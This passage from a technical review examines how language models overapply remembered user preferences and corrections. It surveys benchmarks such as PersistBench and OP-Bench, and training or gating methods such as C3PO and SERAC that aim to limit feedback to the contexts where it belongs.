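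The pairs cover 45 preferences about things like food, films and daily routines. The situations differ in details such as who else is there, who the recommendation is for, how much time or money the user has, and how she feels. GPT-5.5 wrote the pairs and DeepSeek V4 Flash screened them. The models under test were given the preference in a list with 15 other memories and told to use memories when relevant without forcing them into the answer. They responded to each situation in a separate conversation.

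In the selection track, the model picks one of four replies. One follows the preference, two set it aside (with or without saying so), and one answers an unrelated question. The model gets the pair right if it picks the reply that follows the preference when the preference fits, and either reply that sets it aside when it doesn't.

In the writing track, the model writes its own answers. DeepSeek V4 Flash scores each answer 0 if it doesn't rely on the preference, 0.5 if it relies on it implicitly, and 1 if it does so openly or centrally. It also judges whether the answer fits the situation. To get a pair right, the model must use the preference where it fits, not use it at all where it doesn't, and give a fitting answer both times. Lu and colleagues excluded invalid outputs and pairs in which an answer hedged, for example by offering one option for eating alone and another for eating with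 company. This left between 1,011 and 1,153 pairs per model.

| Model | Selectivity, choosing | Both right, choosing (%) | Selectivity, writing | Preference used in both, writing (%) | Both right, writing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 1.5 | 88.7 | 9.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.6 | 59.5 | 6.8 | 83.6 | 10.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.6 | 57.9 | 10.9 | 71.0 | 17.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 56.6 | 58.4 | 3.3 | 90.8 | 5.7 |
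| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.0 | 57.9 | 14.0 | 75.1 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.5 | 55.2 | 10.7 | 81.3 | 13.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.3 | 54.1 | 8.3 | 81.2 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 17.7 | 23.6 | 2.8 | 92.0 | 3.6 |

When the models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71.0 to 92.0% of pairs and got both right in only 3.6 to 18.3%. Claude Opus 5 was the best at choosing replies, but its selectivity was close to zero when it wrote them.

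The two tracks have different scoring rules, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. Looking only at pairs where a model chose the right reply both times avoids most of this problem. In 71.8 to 92.2% of those pairs, the model still used the preference in both of its written answers. So a model that recognizes the right answer in a list won't necessarily write one.

The selection scores may also overstate how selectively the models use memories. When the researchers removed all memories from the prompt, five models still picked the preference-following reply in 30 to 40% of the situations where it fitted and in under 3% of the others. Ordering a pour-over, for example, is reasonable for anyone with money to spend, even if the model has no record of their preferences. The difference between the two rates gives a selectivity of 28 to 37 points, more than half of what the same models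 scored with the memories in place.

When the situation was removed from the prompt, selectivity in choosing fell to about zero, so the models do use the situation. Cutting the list to five memories didn't consistently help, and neither did moving the memories into the user's message or earlier turns of the conversation, so the errors don't seem to come from the length of the list or its position in the prompt.

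### The coffee example

In another pair, the user refuses any coffee that isn't single-origin and poured by hand. She is standing at a market counter and wants advice on her order. In one situation her wristband has enough credit for anything on offer, and in the other it covers only the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose well from the four replies both times, picking an Ethiopian pour-over when she had the credit and the house drip coffee when she didn't.

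Its own answer for the user with plenty of credit also recommended a pour-over. For the user who could afford only the urn, it began "Skip the urn", called the coffee there a poor trade, suggested spending the credit on a pastry, and told her to walk to another coffee shop later. The judge decided that the preference was central to this answer and that the answer didn't fit the situation.

Someone that particular about coffee might welcome the advice. The scoring assumes she wants something she can order now, which is a reasonable reading of "What should I order?" but not the only one. The answer's plainer fault is that her credit covers only the urn, so she may not be able to afford the pastry either.

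Lu and colleagues had two annotators check whether the labels for 200 pairs were sensible, after revising the situations in 107 of those pairs. Both annotators agreed with the intended labels in 180 pairs, and in 16 of the revised pairs both thought the preference fitted the opposite situation. Both accepted the preference-following reply in only 157 of the 200 situations where the preference was supposed to fit.

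No human checked the written answers, so the figures for writing depend on an unvalidated judge. A moderately unreliable judge would be unlikely to produce such a large gap between choosing and writing, but the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern.

### What people would ignore

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) provides a human comparison. Its test, RPEval, labels each preference by how the model should treat it for a given request: ignore it, let it support the answer alongside more general suggestions, or let it dominate the answer. For example, a taste for music with a strong rhythm shouldn't guide the answer when a user asks for audio to fall asleep to.

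When the right label was "ignore", people chose it 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for the small Qwen2.5-7B, although the prompt reminded the models to judge whether each preference applied. When there were three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, people dismissed all of them in 75% of cases, and GPT-5 never did. These models have since been replaced, so the human figures are of more lasting interest. They suggest that the task is manageable, though people depart from the reference label about one time in seven.

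Feng and colleagues report that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. That holds for DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on single preferences, but the least capable of the four models scored lowest. Four models are also too few to establish a trend.

Their remedy resembles the calculation for "Too long" in the previous section. The software lists the user's possible intents and, for each one, has a model write the request that a user with that intent would probably have typed. It ranks the intents by how closely these requests match the actual one, ranks them again by how plausible they are given the user's preferences, and picks the intent with the best combined rank. In written answers to requests with several preferences, this raised the share of preferences that the model handled correctly from 40% to 52%, and the share of requests where it handled every preference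 correctly from 1% to 24%.

The method handled every preference correctly in 73% of cases where a commercial assistant had failed, compared with 48% for a plain prompt. A prompt that only reminded the model to judge whether a preference applied scored 13%, so a reminder can make performance worse.

### Why an instruction helped with letters but hardly with recommendations

For the letters, one added instruction cut Gemini 3 Pro's misapplication from 86.5% to 12.8%. Lu and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt explaining that a preference can be true without being applicable. The five models with complete writing results for this prompt still used the preference in both situations in 54.0% to 85.5% of pairs. GPT-6 Astra improved the most, from 71.0% to 54.0%, and the share of pairs it got right rose from 17.9% to 26.8%. GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash improved a little, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek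 V4 Pro got slightly worse.

The stricter prompt had more effect on choosing, but part of that effect was that models picked the preference-following reply less often overall. Claude Opus 5 picked it in 3.6% of the situations where the preference didn't fit, down from 11.5%, but also in fewer of the situations where the preference did fit, 67.6% instead of 76.4%. Its selectivity therefore barely changed. Four other models became more selective, by about 4 to 13 points.

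Several differences between the two studies could explain why prompting worked so much better for the letters.

One possible explanation is the wording of the ordinary prompt. Yoon and colleagues told the models that memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed", without suggesting that some might be left out, and a model could reasonably take that as a request to use them. Lu and colleagues' ordinary prompt already asked for memories only when relevant, so a stricter version had less to add. This is probably not the whole explanation, because deleting the instruction to use only relevant memories raised wrong choices by less than 3 points in the selection track.

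The letter prompts also contain clearer hints, because they name a court clerk or a tax agent, and the researchers removed cases on which they disagreed. The other study's situations deliberately include no instructions about what to do, so the model has to work out why a companion's hiccups matter. Still, models used the preference in both written answers even on pairs where they had picked the right replies, so missed hints can't explain all the errors.

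Another difference is that setting aside a preference sometimes requires the model to come up with an alternative. It can leave the jokes out of a letter without replacing them, but if it ignores a preference for hand-poured coffee, it has to find something else to recommend. The selection track supplies that alternative, which would explain why models do better there. Lu and colleagues suggest testing this by having the model draft one answer that follows the preference and one that doesn't, then choose between them.

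The scoring by pairs makes little difference. If Gemini 3 Pro's errors under the instruction were independent, then given one suitable and one unsuitable preference, it would apply both about 11% of the time and get both right about 74% of the time. Differences between the models may matter more, since the two studies had no models in common.

Of these explanations, the need to find an alternative answer seems the most convincing, because it also fits the gap between choosing and writing. If it is right, an instruction to leave out unsuitable preferences should work well for tone and formatting but poorly for recommendations. Many corrections, such as "no emojis" or "too long", are about tone or formatting, so the instruction may help with those.

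### Relevant but not applicable

The coffee preference is relevant to an order at a coffee counter however much credit the user has, so a filter that checks only whether a memory is on topic will let it through in both situations. When Lu and colleagues gave a classifier just the preference and the request, it recommended using the preference in 99.4% of pairs. Another classifier, which was also given the situation, judged the preference relevant to both situations in 98.6% of pairs. But when the same classifier had to decide separately whether to apply the preference, it chose to apply it in 87.9% of the situations where it fitted and 25.2% of those where it didn't, a selectivity of 62.7. The situations therefore contain enough information for a fairly good decision if the model considers whether to apply the preference, not just whether it is relevant.

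*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes "baiting questions," which resemble one of the user's interests without being about it. For the user who wants no emojis in emails to her boss, a similar question might be how computers encode emojis. The researchers compared each model with and without memory. GPT-4o-mini's score for avoiding unnecessary personal references on these questions was 99.6 out of 100 without memory, 59.0 with a simple system that retrieves old messages, and 36.6 with MEMOS, a more elaborate memory system. The retrieved memories were similar in meaning to the questions, so a similarity filter would have kept them.

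Adding memory lowered the six models' scores on the whole test by 26 to 61%. About half of the test measures how repetitive the answers are, so the drop isn't the rate at which the models misapplied preferences. The effect may also vary more than these results suggest, since *PersonaMem-v3* reports that memory modules had different and sometimes opposite effects on over-personalization, depending on the model.

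*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models misused memories from an unrelated part of the user's life, such as a school experience when the prompt was about health. The median failure rate was 53%. The researchers used a search procedure to find cases that make models fail, and counted a case as failed if any of three replies misused a memory, so the figure does not estimate how often users would see such failures.

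Even so, GPT-5.2 failed in only 4% of these cases, but had a 41% misapplication rate in the letters. A school experience is easy to recognize as irrelevant to a medical question, whereas a sarcastic tone could in principle go into any letter. The tests use different prompts and scoring, but the comparison suggests that a model can be good at leaving out irrelevant memories and still apply relevant ones in the wrong place.

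The same researchers also tested stored beliefs, which the other studies cover less fully. When a question called for a neutral answer, the median model deferred to the user's recorded opinions or identity in 97.8% of cases. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, 59%. Although these memories aren't preferences about answers, this is misapplication too, because a user who expressed an opinion hasn't asked the model to agree with it from then on.

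Filtering memories more strictly didn't solve the problem. Pulipaka and colleagues kept only memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0% to 60% cut failures with unrelated memories from 50% to zero, but it raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%.

### Possible causes

The comparisons with and without memory show that the notes cause much of the problem. When Lu and colleagues removed the notes in tests of six models, average use of the preference where it didn't fit fell from between 65 and 84 to between 8 and 16, on a scale from 0 to 100. It is less clear why models give the notes so much weight.

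Hu and colleagues found that, per token, models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier words in its prompt as it writes. This is a correlation, so high attention might cause the misuse, or both might result from the model having learned to treat memories as important. To find out, researchers would have to reduce attention to the memories and see whether misuse falls while appropriate use stays the same.

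Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in word choice. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, irrelevant preferences in the prompt made words such as "reunion" and "lively" more probable, and the answer shifted towards a party. The finding shows how an irrelevant preference can steer an answer, but it doesn't explain why the model failed to discount it.

Yoon and colleagues suspect that training causes these errors. They argue that developers reward models for following preferences and give them few examples of preferences they shouldn't apply. As evidence, the reasoning versions of their models scored higher on a separate test of instruction following and also had higher AAR and MR. But this is a correlation across two model families, and in one of them the versions with and without reasoning were trained separately. The researchers didn't train one model with and without examples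 of preferences it shouldn't apply, so their explanation remains a plausible guess.

The effect of prompting is at least consistent with this explanation. Gemini 3 Pro held back most unsuitable preferences when the prompt asked it to, so it could tell what suits a court clerk, but it seems to have treated the notes as orders by default.

Lu and colleagues also hypothesize that reasoning may lead a model to look for ways to satisfy the preference before considering whether to apply it. The advice to find another coffee shop fits this hypothesis, but one example can't confirm it. Pulipaka and colleagues found that reasoning had no consistent effect on how often models misused memories from unrelated parts of life. With reasoning, Kimi K2 misused them less often and Qwen3 235B misused them more often.

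### How far the results apply to corrections

The situations in these tests are mostly synthetic, and researchers often chose them to be difficult. Few real users, for example, want a letter to their landlord formatted as a school newsletter. Milder preferences may do less harm in the wrong place, but they may also be harder for the model to recognize as unsuitable. A user who mostly asks for recipes to cook at home may rarely face a situation where her preferences don't apply. The percentages therefore measure how models perform on test cases, not how often misapplication happens in ordinary use.

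Most of the figures also come from model judges. Yoon and colleagues' judge agreed with a human on 88.7% of 300 cases, but it only had to decide whether a preference shows in a letter, which is fairly simple. It is harder to judge whether an answer uses a preference appropriately. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests judges on this, with cases such as a patient who needs private one-on-one sessions and once said she would prefer a woman "if possible". If she urgently needs a dermatologist, an assistant that chooses mainly by the practitioner's sex gives a real preference too much weight. A judge that only checks whether the preference appears would miss this error.

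These results are limited as evidence about verbal feedback mainly because the models received finished notes rather than corrections. The note "User only drinks hand-poured single-origin" describes a lasting habit and is easy to read broadly. A correction such as "too long" comes with the draft that prompted it, which could help a model apply it narrowly. But a correction is also more like an order than a note is, so a model might apply it even more widely. Stephan and colleagues come closer to testing corrections with a baseline that puts the feedback itself in the prompt.

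These tests also assume the note is accurate. A model that always used its notes at the right times would still misapply a correction that the memory software had recorded wrongly.

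## Training a model to apply feedback only where it belongs

Training a correction into a model's weights also requires teaching the model where the correction applies. Stephan and colleagues, who named the problem of overgeneralization from verbal feedback in 2024, designed C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization) to do this.

### From one sentence to a training set

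C3PO needs one sentence of feedback from the user and no examples. The Python feedback from the first section, for instance, specifies an effect (code without explanations) and a domain (specific Python coding questions). C3PO builds a training set from the feedback in six steps.

1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts that are slightly broader than the domain, such as "Data structures in various languages". Each category must leave room for questions to which the feedback doesn't apply.
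2. For each category, GPT-4 writes in-scope prompts, such as "Write a basic Queue class in Python."
3. For the same categories, it writes near-scope prompts, such as "What good C++ libraries are there for trees?" It then checks its list and rewrites any prompt that falls inside the domain by mistake.
4. The researchers draw out-of-scope prompts at random from an existing collection of mathematics, question-answering and chat prompts.
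5. The model that is to learn the feedback answers all of these prompts without seeing the feedback.
6. For the in-scope prompts only, the same model then sees its answer together with the feedback and writes a revision.

The queue prompt now has two answers, one with an explanation around the code and a revised one with only the code. The C++ question and a question about the Haitian revolution each have only the model's original answer. The near-scope prompts are meant to keep the model from learning never to explain anything.

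In the experiments, each piece of feedback came with 32 categories, 960 near-scope prompts and 960 out-of-scope prompts. The researchers used 80% of the prompts in each category for training and validation and tested on the rest.

### The combined loss

C3PO trains on all three sets at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C3PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{near}}).$$

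The first term is the DPO loss on the in-scope pairs, which makes the revised answer more probable relative to the original. The other two are ordinary fine-tuning losses on the model's own earlier answers. They add no new behavior, but they counteract the first term when it starts to change answers outside the feedback's scope. For example, if the model begins to drop the explanation from its comparison of Python and Julia, its old answer becomes less probable, the third term grows, and training moves the model back toward that answer.

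The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of that pull. Stephan and colleagues found that both had to be above zero. They set $\lambda_1$ to 0.2, though its exact value made little difference. Raising $\lambda_2$ above 0.1 drastically reduced adherence to the feedback on in-scope prompts and barely reduced overgeneralization any further, probably because near-scope and in-scope prompts are so similar that a strong pull towards the old answers on near-scope prompts also affects in-scope ones.

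### What the preference pairs teach

Preference data usually comes from a judge whose standards nobody can write down. Here the preferred answer is always the revision, which makes it possible to work out what DPO will learn. Let $\pi^-(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^+(y \mid x)$ the probability that $y$ is the revised answer. Suppose somebody sees two answers, $y$ and $y'$, and knows only that one is a revision of the other. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $y$ is the revision is

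$$\frac{\pi^+(y)\,\pi^-(y')}{\pi^+(y)\,\pi^-(y') + \pi^+(y')\,\pi^-(y)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi^+(y)}{\pi^-(y)} - \log\frac{\pi^+(y')}{\pi^-(y')}\right).$$

This has the form of the Bradley–Terry model, the standard account of preferences that DPO assumes, in which each answer has a score and the difference between two scores determines which answer wins. The score here is $\log(\pi^+/\pi^-)$, so an answer scores highly if it is much more typical of revisions than of originals. With the original model as the reference, the best policy that DPO can reach on in-scope prompts is

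$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)}{\pi^-(y \mid x)^{1-\beta}}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is $\pi^+$, so the model answers as it would after revising, without seeing the feedback. With $\beta = 2$ it is the geometric mean of $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$, a compromise between the new behaviour and the old. With $\beta$ below 1 it exaggerates the difference between $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$.

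As an invented example, suppose the original model gives bare code 10% of the time and its revisions are bare code 60% of the time. The optimal policy then gives bare code 29% of the time with $\beta = 2$, 60% with $\beta = 1$, and more than 99.99% with $\beta = 0.1$, the value Stephan and colleagues used in training. This explains how the trained model could follow feedback more reliably than the revisions it learned from.

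The same exaggeration applies to accidental differences. If a cheerful opening appears in 50% of the original answers and, for no good reason, in 55% of the revisions, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ uses it 88% of the time, provided the opening is independent of everything else in the answer. The actual training stopped well short of this optimum because the researchers went through the data only once. Still, a user who asked for code alone might also get changes nobody requested.

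The derivation also assumes that the two answers in a pair are drawn independently. In C3PO they aren't, because the model is given the original answer when it writes the revision. The researchers confirmed the formula in a simulation with 100 possible actions, but the draws there were independent. The result also covers only in-scope prompts. How far the new behaviour spreads to other prompts depends on how the model's shared weights change in training, and can only be measured by experiment.

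### The experiment

Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback. They wrote half themselves, including "Use the term 'lol' when responding to text messages from friends", and GPT-4 wrote the other half. For each piece, they trained a separate low-rank adapter on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small model from 2023.

To score a method, they compared its answer to each test prompt with the unmodified model's answer. Where a simple rule could check the feedback, the score $s$ was 1 if only the new answer followed it, −1 if only the old answer did, and 0 otherwise. For the rest, GPT-4 rated which answer followed the feedback better, on a five-point scale that they converted to a range from −1 to 1. They then computed

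$$S_{\text{in}} = \text{mean of } s, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = \text{mean of } |s|, \qquad S_{\text{overall}} = \frac{S_{\text{in}} + (1 - S_{\text{out}})}{2},$$

taking $S_{\text{in}}$ over in-scope prompts and $S_{\text{out}}$ over out-of-scope and near-scope prompts together. A high $S_{\text{in}}$ and a low $S_{\text{out}}$ are good.

| Method | In scope | Out of scope | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
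| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Context distillation | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.6005 |
| Context distillation with negatives | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.4045 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.7065 |

C3PO's overall score is (0.563 + 1 − 0.150) / 2 = 0.7065. A model that never changed would score 0 in both of the other columns and 0.5 overall, so DPO without the protective terms did worse than no training.

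The prompted model changed many answers it should have left alone, even though its prompt said to apply the feedback only where applicable. For example, one piece of feedback asked for a question-and-answer format in brochures for a healthcare clinic. A near-scope prompt asked about developing a chatbot that helps patients choose health insurance. The unmodified model listed the steps involved. With the feedback in its prompt, the model began by advertising an invented product called "HealthNav".

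### Which parts of the method matter

The out-of-scope score fell by about half, from 0.503 to 0.246, when the model was asked to reason about whether the feedback applied. But the in-scope score also fell, from 0.677 to 0.402, so the model mostly became less likely to apply the feedback anywhere. A model this small may also reason poorly about scope, and the result may not carry over to current models.

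Adding negatives (the original answers to near-scope and out-of-scope prompts) had a similar effect on context distillation. The out-of-scope score halved and the in-scope score dropped by about a fifth.

C3PO also trains on negatives, and its out-of-scope score is close to that of context distillation with negatives (0.150 against 0.133), but its in-scope score is much higher (0.563 against 0.367). The negatives therefore seem to account for most of the protection against applying feedback out of scope, while the preference pairs make the model follow the feedback more strongly where it applies. Plain fine-tuning trains the model only on good answers, whereas DPO also trains it on which answer to avoid.

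Training with DPO alone, without the protective terms, raised the out-of-scope score to 0.517, as expected. Surprisingly, it also cut the in-scope score from 0.563 to 0.326. Perhaps training on normal answers keeps the model's writing coherent enough to follow the feedback at all, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

Stephan and colleagues also tried a stricter way to preserve the model's behavior on prompts where the feedback doesn't apply. Fine-tuning on a sampled answer uses only the probabilities of the tokens in that answer. Full distillation compares the trained model's whole distribution over possible next tokens with the original model's, at every position. Full distillation made the model substantially worse at following the feedback on in-scope prompts. They suggest that the model may need to be free to change subtly on other prompts, and they leave open how strict the method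 should be.

Finally, they tested whether a model can combine two pieces of feedback learned separately by adding together the adapter weights for each, using ten pairs. The combined models followed the feedback almost as well as the separate ones and changed no more of the answers to which the feedback didn't apply. This is encouraging for a user who gives corrections over several weeks, but we can't infer much from ten pairs about what happens with thirty adapters, or with two corrections that apply to the same email.

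### How far the claims hold

In the published abstract, Stephan and colleagues claim that C3PO follows feedback "comparably to in-context baselines while reducing overgeneralization by 30%". The scores in the table don't give exactly 30%. The out-of-scope score is 0.503 with plain prompting and 0.150 with C3PO, a reduction of 35 percentage points, or 70% in relative terms. Compared with prompting plus reasoning, the reduction is 10 points, or 39%. The abstract probably means percentage points against plain prompting, rounded down, so readers who take the 30% as a relative reduction will underestimate the effect.

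"Comparably" is generous, since the in-scope score falls by about a sixth, from 0.677 to 0.563, well outside the table's margins of about 0.03 on each figure. On these scores, plain prompting is better only if following the feedback in scope matters more than three times as much as leaving other answers alone.

Whether a method improves on the unmodified model also depends on how often the feedback applies. The overall score weights in-scope and out-of-scope prompts equally, but someone who writes to her boss once a week mostly sends prompts unrelated to the emoji rule. If each prompt counts equally, C3PO beats the unmodified model only when at least 21% of prompts are in scope, and plain prompting only when at least 43% are. These thresholds are rough and probably too high, because half of the score comes from near-scope prompts, which are deliberately similar to in-scope ones and would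 be rarer in practice.

The out-of-scope score also can't be read as a rate of overgeneralization, because it uses absolute values and so counts change in either direction. If the feedback asks for concise work emails, a personal letter raises the score whether it becomes shorter or longer, although only the shortening is overgeneralization. Random variation raises the score too, since two answers from the same unmodified model will often differ a little. The table has no row comparing the unmodified model with itself, so it is unclear how much of the 0.150 is noise.

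The score misses changes unrelated to the feedback. If training for bare code made the model's account of the Haitian revolution less accurate, the score would stay at zero as long as the amount of explanation didn't change. The in-scope score also misses problems unrelated to the feedback. A judge that checks only the format would give full marks to one of C3PO's sample brochures, even though one answer in it ends at "These programs include:" without naming any, and a later answer repeats an earlier sentence word for word.

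The most important limitation is that GPT-4 wrote both the training prompts and the in-scope and near-scope test prompts, from the same categories, so a model scores well if it learns to apply the feedback where GPT-4 would. For example, one in-scope prompt is "How can I implement backprop in Python?" A user who asked for bare code might well want an explanation with this one, because "how can I" can be a request to understand something. C3PO would train the model to leave the explanation out, and this would count as a success on the test.

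The instructions to GPT-4 also excluded doubtful cases. In-scope prompts had to be "so clearly within the topic" that a person would always edit the answer, and near-scope prompts had to be so clearly outside it that a person never would. A chat message to the boss, which the emoji rule may or may not cover, would fit neither description. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to tell similar prompts apart when the feedback clearly applies to one and not the other.

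The domain was also clear because the feedback stated it. The instructions for generating feedback required GPT-4 to join an effect to a domain with a word such as "when" or "for", and the templates for writing prompts take the domain as a separate input. Feedback such as "too long" has no domain, so someone would first have to infer one. C3PO would then train the model on that guess, with 960 near-scope examples to reinforce it.

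### Leaving the scope in the prompt

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, also trained a model on pairs of original and revised answers. Their goal was for the model to avoid any topic named in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts at the start of a conversation. In their example, a chatbot for applicants to British universities is instructed not to bring up American ones. The training teaches the model to obey such instructions in general, and each instruction applies only to the conversation that contains it.

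The researchers had GPT-4 list about 2,500 pairs of alternatives, such as Nike and Adidas. Another model wrote conversations in which a chatbot drifts from the permitted topic in a pair to the forbidden one, then criticized the last reply and rewrote it. Training with DPO on the original and rewritten replies taught the model to steer away from the forbidden topic. The loss has no separate term for other prompts, but the researchers set $\beta$ fairly high, at 0.5, to keep the model close to its starting point.

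Before training, a model with 13 billion parameters mentioned the forbidden topic in 34% of test conversations, whether or not the system prompt forbade it. After training, it mentioned the topic in 15% of conversations with the instruction and still in 34% without it. GPT-4 mentioned it in 13% with the instruction. Since the two sets of conversations differed only in the instruction, the unchanged 34% is evidence that training hadn't made the model less likely to change the subject in general. Its average score on a set of standard benchmarks also stayed about the same (61.4 before, 61.8 after).

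The test conversations used pairs of topics that weren't in the training data. That is a good test of whether the model learned the general skill, but it can't show whether the model now avoids the topics it practised avoiding, even without an instruction to. If many training conversations steered away from Adidas, one could check this by asking the model about Adidas with no instruction. It is also unclear whether a model told to avoid Adidas would start avoiding Puma. Castricato and colleagues leave the spread of avoidance to later work.

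Unlike C3PO, this approach does not require a new training run for every correction, but somebody has to decide which instructions belong in each prompt.

### Later training methods

Protective terms like C3PO's don't seem to have become standard. *More Than a Score* (2026), which applies verbal feedback to recommendation systems, cites only one paper for constraining changes in unrelated contexts when it reviews earlier methods. Tayal and colleagues' survey doesn't include scope among its four open challenges, which are the quality of feedback models, the design of tools, adversarial feedback and the lack of formal guarantees.

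Luo and colleagues train what they call a feedback-conditional policy. It learns to produce the kind of answer that would receive a given comment:

$$\pi_\theta(o \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p_{\text{env}}(c \mid x, o).$$

Here $o$ is an answer to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and $p_{\text{env}}(c \mid x, o)$ is the probability that a critic would make comment $c$ about that answer. The first stage of training fits the model to logged prompts, answers and comments, with the comment placed before the prompt. Afterwards, a user can start her prompt with a comment she wants to be true of the answer, such as that the code is correct and compact.

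The objective has no term that protects other prompts. Its first stage still provides some protection, because the ideal policy gives exactly the original model's answers when averaged over all the comments a critic might make. This guarantee no longer holds in the second stage, which trains only on answers written in response to positive comments.

A more serious gap for scope is that the theory covers only comments that could occur with a given prompt in the training data. Praise for compact code, for example, wouldn't occur with a question about the Haitian revolution. If a user leaves that comment in place for every prompt, the theory doesn't determine how the model answers the history question, which is the out-of-scope case. Luo and colleagues mainly compare task performance with that of models trained on scalar rewards, so their results don't settle this either.

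Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, self-distillation from user replies, also has no term that preserves the model's behavior on prompts outside its training conversations. They measured side effects by running general benchmarks before and after training. Most scores rose or stayed level, but Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a set of hard prompts that mostly test mathematics and coding. Qwen3-8B fell from 14.0 to 13.4 on the same set when trained on unfiltered conversations. Both declines are small, and the set isn't strictly out of scope because the training conversations can also include coding questions.

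The paper also examines replies that have nothing to do with the model's answer. In one example, a user gets a draft email and then asks "What is 27*4?" Adding that question to the model's prompt barely changes the probabilities it gives the words of the draft, so the model learns almost nothing from the exchange. This helps keep the model from treating unrelated replies as complaints, but it doesn't limit where the model applies a genuine complaint.

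In another example, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and the method penalizes words such as "Hey" and "Just" in the draft. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the model will write more formally when the user needs help with work emails in future. But their figure shows only the penalties on one draft, and the model might also become more formal in messages to friends. Their tests of personalization don't address this either. A simulated user who preferred concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries preferred them every time, so applying the preference everywhere was the right policy. After 200 interactions, the trained model's answers won more than 95% of comparisons with the original model's, but a model that overgeneralized completely could have done just as well.

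C3PO's near-scope prompts would make this easy to check. For example, after training a model on the complaint "I said YES or NO only", a researcher could ask it open questions about water and see whether its answers had become shorter.

Other recent work limits changes within a single answer. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared kinds of feedback for training a model to solve problems. A step-by-step critique of the model's reasoning gave results 5.3 points better than showing it the reference solution and 16.1 points better than a right-or-wrong reward. The critique mainly changed the tokens where the reasoning had failed and left the correct steps alone. This helps the model apply a comment to the right part of an answer, but it can still apply the correction to the wrong prompts.

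In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model called DITTO to imitate people, such as students or chatbot users. The model writes a draft, a judge criticizes it, and the model writes a second version after seeing the criticism. Training then reinforces whichever versions score well. The training objective again has no term for unrelated prompts. The average score over ten tasks rose from 0.533 to 0.726, compared with 0.678 for training on the scores alone. The training was meant to improve all ten tasks, so the average doesn't show whether the model's behavior changed outside the intended scope.

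They also found that, in simulated conversations where a character has a secret to keep, training on scores alone made the model worse at keeping it, while training with verbal feedback preserved this ability better. A possible reason is that a written criticism can mention the leaked secret even when the conversation otherwise went well, whereas the leak may not show in a single score. If so, detailed feedback may prevent some side effects without a protective term, but only those the critic mentions.

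## Keeping feedback outside the weights and deciding when to use it

A developer who doesn't want to retrain a model can store feedback as text and check whether any of it applies to each new prompt. The component that checks is called a gate. C3PO has to set the scope of a correction before training starts, when nobody knows which prompts the user will send. A gate can use the actual prompt, but it has to determine the scope again for each one.

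### Three designs from 2022

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, built a system called SERAC around a language model whose weights stay frozen. SERAC adds a memory of corrections (which they call edits), a scope classifier, and a second model that answers when an edit applies. For an edit $z$ and a prompt $x$, the classifier estimates the probability $g(z, x)$ that the prompt is in scope. SERAC takes the edit $z^*$ with the highest probability and answers with

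$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) < 0.5,\\ h(z^*, x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the original model and $h$ is the second model, which sees both the edit and the prompt. A birthday message to the user's sister should score below 0.5 on the emoji rule. The original model then writes it exactly as if nobody had corrected anything.

SERAC's classifier learns from edits paired with in-scope and out-of-scope prompts. It learns to judge scope in general, so it can handle new edits without further training. C3PO needs similar data, but a new set for every correction.

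On a hard set of factual questions, with ten edits stored at once, SERAC gave the desired answer to 91% of in-scope questions and changed 3% of its out-of-scope answers. Fine-tuning on the edits gave the desired answer to 32% and changed 11%. Most of SERAC's remaining errors came from its classifier, which was right on 85.5% of the hardest in-scope questions, while the second model was right on 98.7%. In a fact-checking test, the classifier correctly identified only 70.6% of the hard out-of-scope claims.

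Another test used edits closer to verbal feedback, such as an instruction to be negative about bananas. SERAC scored 0.99 out of 1 for following them, with no measurable change on other topics. But the test had no prompts about closely related topics, so it isn't clear whether the model would also have become negative about plantains.

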